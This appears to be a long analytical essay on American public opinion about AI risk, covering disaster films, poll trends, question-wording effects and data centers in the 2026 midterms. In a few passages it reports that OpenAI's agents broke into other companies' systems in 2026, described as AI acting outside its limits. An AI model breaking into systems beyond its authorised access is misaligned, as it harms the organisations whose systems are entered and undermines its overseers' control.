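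The conclusion from American surveys was more positive. Leiserowitz's essay *The Day After Tomorrow* reports that 83% of people who saw the film were concerned about global warming, against 72% of those who didn't. Viewers were also more supportive of climate policy, and the film affected how they intended to vote. Leiserowitz adjusted for demographic and political differences, which reduces the self-selection problem but doesn't account for differences in curiosity about the climate. The remaining problem may be fairly small here, since only 5% of the Norwich audience came out of interest in climate or environmental films, while 74% came because they liked the trailer. A documentary about Ray Kurzweil or AI would probably attract a larger share of people already interested in its subject.

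Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". But about a tenth of Americans saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by about one point. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the original article, also notes in its abstract that many Americans were concerned about global warming but fewer actively worried about it, and offers this as a reason the issue ranked low among national priorities. Leiserowitz ran another survey four months after the release to look for lasting effects, but the essay doesn't report its results separately.

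Leiserowitz also describes a study of visits to climate websites, which were up from ten days before the film's release until 19 days after it. The increase lasted only about a month and began before the public had seen the film, so the publicity must have caused some of it.

*The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States, reached far more people. About 100 million watched it on November 20, 1983, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). For *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), Schofield and Pavelchak surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Unusually, they measured the salience of nuclear war and whether people thought their own political actions could help prevent it. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a film can make an issue more salient.

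Fear doesn't necessarily lead to action. Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would be less inclined to try to stop a nuclear war after watching the film, because it frightened them without giving them a clear way to remove the threat. His sample of 63 undergraduates was too small to establish whether this was true, but a film about AI could have the same effect, since ordinary viewers have no obvious way to help, as they do with recycling for the environment.

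Ronald Reagan may have been the film's most important viewer. He watched it at Camp David a month before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". Craig (2023), in an article titled *The Day After*, credits the film with helping to turn Reagan toward a less dangerous policy. The diary shows only that the film upset him, and presidents change course for many reasons. Still, a survey of the public would miss any influence the film had on a leader.

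### Does *The Terminator* help?

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films such as *The Terminator* help audiences imagine losing control of AI, but think that killer robots and heroic rescues make an AI takeover seem as fictional as superhero villains. Tomasik, and later a reader commenting on *Paper Summary*, an account of a study by Georgiadis, made much the same point. Specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained instead that popular stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. Some thought that stories about superintelligence did this too.

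These are opinions, and none of them comes from an experiment that showed *The Terminator* to one group and a different film to another. The best available evidence is the comparison with *The Day After Tomorrow*, which partly supports both sides. The film made its audience more concerned but less convinced that they would live to see the danger. Several members of the discussion groups explained that, because they knew the world couldn't freeze in a day, they didn't know how much else in the film to discount. Someone who rejects time-traveling robots might similarly reject the idea that people could lose control of AI.

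The nuclear film had an advantage because viewers could check the fiction against real events. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that its audience knew about Hiroshima and that millions of people still remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. There was no comparable AI event when they wrote in 2025. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in 2026 gives audiences one real case of AI acting outside its limits, though on a far smaller scale than anything in a film.

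One of the Norwich viewers complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started", and thought the film would have had more impact if it had made that clear. Another said the same story from the BBC, narrated in a northern English accent, would have made people wonder how serious it was.

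## What do Americans now believe about the dangers of AI?

Slightly more than half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, and that share has barely moved since 2023. Our World in Data points out that few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long enough to reveal a trend. The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has done so since 2021. It asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series.

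| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew worded the 2021 question a little differently, describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks humans typically do. Nearly all the rise came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Pew finished its latest survey about three weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, so the series can't show whether that news worried people.

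Overall concern about AI held steady, but it rose among young adults and fell among people aged 50 to 64. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, the share of people under 30 who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%.

YouGov, a polling company whose respondents choose to join its panel, asks how concerned people are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth." In April 2023, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023) and 36% by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. It was 37% in March 2025, 43% that June, and 45% in a poll completed on April 2, 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

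Fear of extinction has risen again since 2024, but in April 2026 it was no higher than three years earlier. Amodei dates the peak of worry to 2023 and 2024, so the low point came somewhat sooner than he remembers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* describes a similar turn in general attitudes, which had been improving before more people than in past years said that AI does more harm than good.

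In February 2026, 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to another Pew study, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). In late September, after the break-in and Amodei's call to slow down, the figure was 64%, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), a report for AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC. But the two pollsters offered different answer choices. In Pew's survey, 16% said they weren't sure, while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's chose "too quickly," "too slowly" or "about the right pace." The comparison gives no sign of a surge in alarm, but it is too rough to rule out a small increase.

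### Which dangers worry people most

In spring 2026, YouGov asked each respondent to rate ten possible effects of AI, chosen at random from a list of 15. The table below shows nine of the 15, plus extinction, which YouGov asked about separately.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 18% |
| Less human oversight in decision-making | 57% | 23% |
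| Political propaganda | 56% | 18% |
| Erosion of personal privacy | 54% | 27% |
| More powerful surveillance states | 52% | 23% |
| Concentration of power in technology companies | 46% | 28% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 31% |
| Creation of harmful weapons | 44% | 28% |
| Worse mental health problems | 43% | 29% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 27% |

Misinformation comes first, and extinction is far behind every narrower harm. YouGov's list didn't mention children or energy. In a separate survey about technology in general, YouGov found that 79% were concerned about its effects on children's development, a little below misinformation (84%) and privacy (83%). The evidence on energy is only indirect. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), an Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll, reports that most adults want the government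 to make minimizing AI's environmental harm a high priority. Such harm could include electricity use, but also water, land or pollution.

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but job losses rank lower among their concerns than one might expect. In June 2026, 71% told Pew that AI will lead to fewer American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a steeper rise in the share who expect fewer job opportunities, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Most workers, however, seem to expect the losses to fall on others. In the spring of 2026, only 36% of employed people told YouGov they were concerned about losing their own job, hours or pay to AI, about the same as the 35% in July 2023.

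Loss of control is the hardest danger to rank. About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. About as many said the same about protecting workers, but only about half did about promoting innovation.

Large majorities in both parties want human control of AI, but this includes control of ordinary software, not just superintelligence. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. In Morning Consult's poll for a technology think tank, *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026), 79% said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Someone could hold both views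 without having considered whether an AI system might resist being switched off.

In mid-September 2026, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to do harm, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. When the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, asked voters to choose which worried them more, economic disruption or AI falling out of human control, they leaned toward economic disruption.

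### How many people fear extinction

The share of Americans who fear extinction from AI depends on how pollsters ask about it. When asked directly, 45% say they are at least somewhat concerned, but fewer think it will happen. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that in a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. When YouGov asked people in several Western countries to pick the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% in each country included robots or AI, while over half chose nuclear war.

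The drop from 45% to 27% partly reflects an ambiguity in the word "concerned." A participant in *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people may be reporting how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, or something else, such as only that extinction would be terrible. YouGov's list removes much of this ambiguity because people had to judge AI against other threats.

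None of these answers is truly unprompted, since the pollster had already brought up either AI or extinction. People who talk more freely about AI often start with dangers other than extinction. Job loss was already among the top reasons for concern in Pew's 2021 survey. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who spoke to the Associated Press about the AP-NORC poll, said his main worry was losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody," and added that people relate to it. One interview can't show how common this is, but it illustrates that someone can have both fears and worry mainly about the nearer one.

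A quarter of voters called human extinction from AI likely but left AI out of their top two issues, and only 6% of all voters included it. Jain's headline says that this quarter think AI could end humanity "and don't care." That is too harsh, because they may care and still rank two other issues higher, just as a voter can fear nuclear war but name rent as the bigger problem.

### How the question changes the answer

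In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 Americans for Yahoo, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence," Android Central reports. About five months later, YouGov asked how likely AI was to become more intelligent than people, and 54% said this was likely or had already happened, while 27% said it was unlikely.

These majorities contradict each other, and it is unlikely that so many people changed their minds in five months. More probably, many have no settled opinion and tend to accept whatever statement a pollster presents. Survey researchers call this tendency acquiescence. It is a particular problem with questions that ask people whether they agree with a statement or how likely it is. A fairer method is to ask which of two opposing statements is closer to the respondent's view.

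Acquiescence can also make dramatic beliefs look widespread. Android Central's headline about the same Yahoo poll was that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. If a majority did call that likely, at least a tenth of the sample must have said both that AI would probably destroy humanity and that it would probably never surpass human intelligence. Both could be true, since a machine less intelligent than humans could start a nuclear war, but few people are likely to have reasoned that way.

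Poll results also depend on the answers offered. In early 2026 Pew and the Annenberg Public Policy Center each asked about the future impact of AI and allowed people to say it would be equally positive and negative. Nearly a third chose that answer, and only 16% in Pew's poll and 17% in Annenberg's expected a positive impact. YouGov instead offered "neither positive nor negative", which fewer people chose, and 31% expected positive effects. Comparing these polls without accounting for the different options could make it look as if the share of optimists had nearly doubled within weeks.

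Another weakness of questions about importance is that people can call everything important. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* reports that 81% of voters think it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Respondents gave up nothing by saying so, and a voter who cared only about jobs would have given the same answer as one who cared about extinction.

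Campaign groups often include part of their argument in their survey questions. The Future of Life Institute (2025), for example, found that half of Americans think it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm people if companies built it "without proper safeguards." That condition makes it awkward to disagree, and serious harm need not mean extinction.

The figure isn't an outlier, though. In an independent October 2025 survey with plainer wording, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% of respondents saw AI as very or extremely risky for society.

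The AI Policy Institute (2026), another campaign group, began one question in June 2026 by telling respondents that the federal government had been working with major AI companies to let government experts test the most advanced AI. This makes such testing sound moderate, because respondents learn that it already happens and that the companies take part.

Campaigners hardly need such an introduction to find support for regulation in general. Without one, 75% told YouGov that AI should be more regulated, and 48% said much more. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, 77% called it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Opinion is much less firm on specific measures. When YouGov asked about the federal government blocking state AI laws, 40% were opposed, 31% were in favor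 and 30% weren't sure. CBS News found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, so de Garis's Terrans, who would forbid the most advanced machines altogether, can't count on support from everyone who is worried about AI.

### Who worries more

Party differences are recent and depend on the question. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to be more concerned than excited from 2021 until June 2025, when Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats felt this way. By September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly.

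Some of this gap probably reflects who is president. Donald Trump opposes slowing AI down, so answering "too quickly" can be a way to criticize him. Gottfried and colleagues found a similar reversal in trust. Between 2024 and 2026, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers when AP-NORC asked about keeping AI under human control, a topic that doesn't involve criticizing anyone in particular.

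Women are more pessimistic about AI than men. In Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men*, 17% of women expect AI to benefit them personally, compared with 29% of men. Lack of experience doesn't fully explain the difference, because the same study found that 44% of each sex use ChatGPT.

People who use AI regularly view it more favorably than adults as a whole. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly said it would be good for society and 27% said it would be bad, while 47% of all adults expected bad effects. This is probably because people who already like AI are more likely to use it, not because using it makes them worry less. The share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, yet concern among adults overall didn't fall.

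AI experts are much less worried than the public. Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts in 2024 and found that 15% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51% of the public. Experts may also think extinction is less likely. The estimate from the 2023 survey of AI researchers was much lower than participants' starting estimates in AI Impacts' experiment, although one result was a median and the other an average.

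### Where the worry comes from

Most arguments for AI risk assume that AI will become far more capable than it is now. Many Americans don't seem to expect this, at least not soon. YouGov asked how AI compares with professionals at various tasks now and how it will compare in ten years. On creating software, 34% said AI was already better than professionals and 37% thought it would be in a decade. The figures were 26% and 28% for scientific research, and 12% and 14% for running a business. If people who expect so little change in ten years are worried about AI, it is probably not because they accept Good's argument about an intelligence explosion.

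Distrust of the companies better explains much of the concern. In a May 2026 poll by CBS News (2026), 78% said AI companies and developers were trying to encourage people to use AI to replace human workers, and the same share said they were encouraging uses that would give the companies themselves more power. Most respondents also credited them with a good aim, as 71% said they were encouraging the use of AI for scientific and medical advances. In Pew's February survey, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. More than twice as many people told YouGov they were very concerned about technology companies concentrating power as about the end of the human race.

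A minority may have been persuaded by the arguments themselves. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults. But people rated their own knowledge, and someone who has watched many alarming videos might rate it highly. Pollsters could test this more directly by asking people whether they have heard that a machine with a harmless goal might have reason to resist being switched off, and whether they believe it.

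People who distrust the AI companies and people who accept the arguments about AI risk can agree on many measures, such as putting independent inspectors inside OpenAI. They would disagree if an honest, publicly owned laboratory set out to build superintelligence. Such a laboratory would answer most of the first group's complaints, but Yudkowsky and Soares would still expect everyone to die.

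## How much did AI weigh in the 2026 American elections?

On November 3, 2026, about three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies' systems, Americans elected a new House, a third of the Senate and many governors. Democrats won back the House. In NBC News' exit poll, 23% of voters called data centers crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor, Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. Data centers are large buildings full of computers on which companies train and run AI. Other outlets described the result as being about "AI and data centers", but either way the subject seems to have mattered a lot to 56% of voters.

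A week later, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described a postelection poll with a very different result. "AI was literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote," he told a Newsweek webinar, which Mills (2026) covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

### How 56% and 1% can both be right

The exit poll asked voters to rate several issues separately, so they could call every one crucial, and many nearly did. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that the share rating an issue either "crucial" or "major" was 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran, 73% for immigration enforcement and 56% for AI and data centers.

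If 100 voters had answered in these proportions, each rating all five issues, they would have given 382 ratings of "crucial" or "major", nearly four per person. Fifty-six would have rated data centers that highly, while ten would not have done so for corruption and eleven would not have done so for the cost of living. At least 35 voters would have rated all three issues highly, even if those ten and eleven were different people who all gave data centers a high rating.

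If each of the 100 voters had to name the one thing that drove their vote, someone who rated four issues highly would have to drop three. If prices, corruption or Donald Trump nearly always came first, only one voter might name AI, even though nobody had changed their mind.

Every issue looks important when voters rate each one separately. Cygnal's question instead made voters choose one issue, so AI would score zero even if it were every voter's second most important issue. In the separate ratings, the share who chose "crucial" is somewhat more informative than the combined figure, because fewer people used that answer. Roughly half of voters called corruption crucial and roughly half said the same of the cost of living, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Each figure is about twice the share for data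 centers.

A few days before the election, the polling firm TrueDot ran an experiment on this problem with 1,952 registered voters, whom it split randomly into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, Lundry reports, just 33% said data centers had influenced them.

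OpenAI, which needs data centers, paid for the survey and presumably preferred the lower number. But TrueDot assigned people to the two versions at random, so the sponsor's interest can't explain the 24-point gap between them. That interest could explain why anyone asked the question, and it is a reason not to treat 33% as the true figure. A yes-or-no question makes it easy to answer "no", and some people who would have chosen "some" probably did.

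The results fall as the question gets more demanding. The table includes an NBC poll from October, which Reason describes.

| What voters had to do | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rate data centers as a factor, separately from other issues | Exit poll | 56% crucial or major |
| Say how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced them | TrueDot, one half | 57% "a lot" or "some" |
| First say whether those positions influenced them at all | TrueDot, other half | 33% |
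| Name the most important issue facing the country | NBC, October | 3% chose AI data centers |
| Name the most important issue in their vote | TrueDot | 3% chose data centers |
| Name what drove their vote | Cygnal | 1% chose AI |

In TrueDot's survey, data centers came 14th of 15 issues. They did somewhat better on a different question, where 10% wanted Washington to make them a priority in 2027, compared with 38% for the economy and 27% for grocery costs. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. People can want strict rules for an industry and still choose their member of Congress for other reasons.

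### AI, or AI data centers?

"AI data centers" is probably closer to what voters in the exit poll were asked about than "AI and data centers", the phrase in many reports. The Associated Press and CBS News, which both helped to commission the voter survey, used the first phrase, CBS News in *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* uses the second, following the news service Stateline, and that wording suggests that voters were thinking about AI in general.

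A voter who feared superintelligence but had no opinion about data centers could reasonably have called "AI and data centers" crucial to her vote, but not "AI data centers". If the question used the narrower phrase, the 56% measures how many voters cared about data centers. It would leave out people who worried only about AI itself and include people who worried only about their electricity bills.

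The networks' figures also don't confirm one another, because they come from a shared survey. The polling company SSRS interviewed about 80,000 voters for the Associated Press, ABC, CBS, CNN, Fox, NBC and Versant. NBC and CBS both reported that 76% would oppose a data center in their community, and the Associated Press reported about three-quarters, but all three were probably reporting the same result.

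Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quotes an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. About two-thirds opposed the construction of new data centers in the United States. The headline of ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) includes both findings, but only the 57% measures opinion of AI's effect on society. That figure is higher than in polls such as Pew's, partly because hardly anyone took a middle position.

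### A fast rise from a low start

Data centers were barely a political issue in 2025. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a Heatmap poll from that September that found the public evenly split, with 44% supporting them. About a year later, roughly two-thirds opposed them in the ABC poll. In *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*, Desjardins and Anderson write that opposition to AI data centers seemed to unite midterm voters who were divided on many other issues.

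AI's importance to voters rose more slowly. In January 2026, Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, though it was rising faster than any other. In a June poll by Echelon Insights, 1% of voters named AI as their top issue, and 4% named it as a first or later choice. In July, the leading issues in Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) were the economy at 27%, immigration at 16% and healthcare at 13%.

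AI therefore went from almost nobody's top issue in January to the top issue of between 1% and 3% of voters in the autumn. The pollsters used different lists, some with "AI" as an option and others with "data centers", so the numbers can't show whether the share grew between June and November. Reason, which called the midterms a "data center election", points out that even 3% is far more than in 2024, when no one would have given that answer. That is a reasonable point about the direction of change, but AI was still near the bottom of such lists.

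Economic issues were far ahead. Inflation has been the top issue in YouGov's regular polls since 2022, and on the eve of the election it led the next issue, jobs and the economy, by 19 points. In the Associated Press survey, about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the country's top issue and about 3 in 10 named the state of democracy, so not many named anything else. In Marquette's polling, Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but ranked the issue below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

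Cygnal itself reached a different judgment before the election. In August, its *Poll* (2026) listed data centers among five forces shaping the midterm electorate, along with turnout, populism, distrust and economic frustration. Both judgments could be right, because data centers may have added to voters' distrust of politicians and anger about prices, and those voters would then have named prices or corruption as their main concern.

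### Forty of forty-one

Voters in ten states also decided directly on data centers, in 41 local measures counted by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks American elections. They approved 27 that restricted data centers or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction or made way for it. Opponents of data centers lost only in Harwood, North Dakota.

Published versions of this count differ. A Talking Points Memo article by survey researchers (2026) says voters approved limits in 40 of 41 cases, though in 13 cases they rejected something instead. The day after the election, Reason counted two exceptions rather than one. Lundry, who ran a website that tracked the votes, includes 47 measures, with the same single exception and the same 13 rejections, so the six extra measures must all be restrictions that passed.

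In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers in February. Residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted against each rezoning. Voters in Ashville, Ohio, canceled their village's agreement with EdgeConneX for two data centers and a gas plant by a similar margin. In Morgan County, Illinois, 88% of more than 10,000 voters favored restrictions.

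The margins depended on what kind of measure people were voting on, as Lundry's averages show.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restricting data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Temporary halt | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
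| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, required the developer of a very large data center to post a bond before seeking a tax break, and 87% approved it. In Harwood, about 75% of 430 voters rejected a planning rule that called for an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. Without Harwood, support for planning rules averaged 57%. Voters there may have disliked paperwork or limits on property more than they liked data centers, so the Harwood result is poor evidence that any town wanted a data center.

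These landslides show which side voters take on data centers when asked directly, but they don't show how much weight voters would give the issue when choosing between two candidates. A voter doesn't have to give up anything else to oppose a data center on a ballot measure, because she can vote against the rezoning and then choose her senator for unrelated reasons.

The towns weren't typical either. Many of these measures existed because a developer had arrived or residents had organized, as in Wilmington. Lundry counted about 260,000 votes across all 47, a tiny part of the national electorate. In the national polls, about three-quarters of respondents opposed a data center in their own community, which is better evidence that opposition is widespread. It was 87% among Democrats, 78% among independents and 62% among Republicans.

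### What people had against data centers

Some observers see the votes as a protest against AI. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centers represent voters' fear of "being replaced by AI" and losing their livelihoods, as well as rising energy prices. Others think people objected to living near a large industrial site, as they might object to a quarry or an airport.

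In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed having a data center in their community. Opponents could explain their reasons in their own words. Environmental damage, including water use, came up in 28% of answers, noise and other effects on quality of life in 15%, broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and utility costs in 10%.

TrueDot's respondents chose higher electricity bills most often (23%), followed by harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water (13%). The surveys' results for bills differ, perhaps because more people think of bills when a pollster suggests them. The results for AI are similar, with roughly one person in seven choosing it as their main objection.

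Even that seventh doesn't measure belief in AI risk. One person the August researchers placed in this group wanted AI "a lot more developed and proven safe" before companies deployed it on a massive scale. That could refer to loss of control or to chatbots that give bad medical advice. The group might also include someone who distrusts the industry because it pays too little tax.

The strongest sign that the dispute over data centers is local comes from a Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters. They split evenly, 40% to 40%, on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. If people mainly wanted to stop AI, distance should hardly matter, because a model trained in Texas can replace a New Jersey accountant as easily as one trained next door. Noise, however, affects only people nearby. Still, local nuisance can't explain why 40%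 objected to data centers they would never see or hear.

Lundry thinks the election was about affordability, and that data centers were the one part of the problem people could see and vote against. He cites a University of Houston poll in which 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their electricity bill, and a Consumer Reports survey in which one in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay for power. His explanation fits the national rankings well, but it fits the August survey less well, since only one in ten respondents mentioned utility costs unprompted.

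Buchanan heard other complaints in focus groups with voters. People called data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Some wondered whether technology companies would use them for surveillance or to collect more personal data. When the moderators explained that data centers also support GPS and Netflix, participants replied that those services already worked fine and asked why anyone needed more.

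These complaints, none of which is about water or noise, resemble the distrust of technology companies that earlier polls found. They suggest that people judge a data center partly by who will profit from it. A factory also uses power and water, but it employs people who live nearby. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the same webinar that voters felt "the world was spinning faster and less and less in their control" and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Young union members in Michigan told him they were worried about the careers they were just starting.

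Focus groups can't show how common a feeling is, and both men were reporting from memory. CBS News found some support for their accounts in its much larger exit poll, where voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a local data center, and those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. But another attitude, such as dislike of big business, could lead voters both to think AI is harmful and to oppose a data center.

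The evidence fits a local dispute that wider unease about AI has made more bitter. People mostly give practical reasons for their opposition. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, warned at the webinar against dismissing those reasons as irrational, but he also thought that broader anxieties about AI influenced how people saw the buildings. People don't always know why they dislike something, so the share who mention AI may understate its influence. Researchers could estimate that influence by describing the same building, with the same noise and demand for water and power, to two randomly assigned groups, telling one that it was for AI and the other that it was for storing hospital records. The difference in opposition would be the part due to AI.

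### Did AI change who won?

Some candidates who attacked data centers won important races. Sherrod Brown beat Senator Jon Husted in Ohio by about five points after calling him "the face of data centers in Ohio" in advertisements. In an August memo, the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee had reportedly called data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt new data center approvals. Another Democrat who had campaigned partly on such a halt won the governorship of Georgia. The party hadn't held either governorship for decades.

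CBS News' polling team wrote that opposition to data centers "benefited Democratic candidates", on the grounds that most people who opposed data centers voted for Democrats. CBS News's election-night report (2026) also said that Ohioans who opposed a data center in their community had voted for Brown. Both results could have occurred even if data centers didn't change anyone's vote.

Suppose that 100 Democrats, 100 Republicans and 100 independents vote. Party members all vote for their own party's candidate, and the independents split evenly, so the result is a tie. Suppose also that 87 of the Democrats, 78 of the independents and 62 of the Republicans oppose a local data center, matching the shares in the exit poll. The Democrat wins these 227 opponents by 126 votes to 101, or about 56% to 44%, and loses the other 73 voters by about 33% to 67%. This difference could be mistaken for an effect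 of data centers on voting, although everyone in the example voted by party or at random.

The August survey partly addresses this problem. Among people opposed to data centers, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opponents were still more likely to favor Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. The researchers conclude that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to their defeat.

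The influence could also run the other way, with opinions of Trump shaping opinions of data centers. Trump was the country's most prominent supporter of data centers, and said that people who wanted "squalor" and "crime-infested areas" should do without them. Someone who had turned against him over prices or the war in Iran might have turned against data centers because he liked them. Party and ideology don't fully capture that change in opinion, and a survey taken once, in August, can't show which opinion came first.

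Voters had plenty of reasons besides AI to punish the president's party. The Pulse of NH's *ABC News Voter Polls explain how Democrats won the US House* reports that 53% of House voters strongly disapproved of Trump, and that this group backed Democrats by 89 points. The three-quarters who thought the economy was in bad shape backed Democrats by 40 points. Aidan Yao, an investment strategist quoted by Reuters, thought the elections looked more like a referendum on AI than on Trump. CBS News's (2026) account of how Democrats won called them "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump" and didn't mention AI. The polls support CBS's view. Voters in the Associated Press survey were split on which party would handle AI better, so Democrats had no general advantage on the subject.

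Evidence from the campaigns is mixed. Shortly before the vote, strategists from both parties told the New York Post that messages against data centers were doing badly. Afterwards, an analyst compared advertising with results and found that Democrats who stressed data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason argues that by November nearly every candidate had turned against data centers, so Democrats couldn't gain much by doing the same. The pattern may also reflect where the candidates ran. Democrats in Ohio or Texas need an unusual issue, unlike those in safe seats, and would be expected to do worse whatever their advertisements were about.

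Abbott was one of the politicians who changed position late. He had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for data centers. Hinojosa criticized this as a pause in name only. Mamo noted that Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, also became more skeptical of data centers as the election approached. Shapiro won and Abbott lost, so the change of position doesn't explain either result.

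An issue that few voters nationally put first could still have decided a close race. Brown won by about five points, so he would have lost if a little over 2.5% of voters had switched from him to Husted. If 3% of Ohio's voters put data centers first, as 3% did nationally, and all of them would otherwise have voted for Husted, they would have shifted the margin by six points. But most of these voters may already have been Democrats, in which case the effect would have been close to zero. To find out, someone would have had to ask the same Ohioans about data centers and their voting intentions before the issue became prominent, and again in November.

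It is easier to show that the issue changed what politicians promised. Abbott and Shapiro changed their positions before anyone had voted, and Mamo read this as a response to public anger, though he hadn't seen their private polls. Hinojosa now has a promise to keep in a state that one research firm estimates will have about a quarter of the data center capacity due to open in the United States by 2030.

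## Are American parties and political money dividing over AI?

Politicians who change their promises about data centers, as Abbott and Shapiro did, may only be adopting views that voters already hold. If both parties move the same way, the issue doesn't divide them. Nearly every politician claims to want safe AI, so safety in general is a valence issue. Valence issues can decide elections, but people usually sort into parties over position issues, on which they want opposite outcomes.

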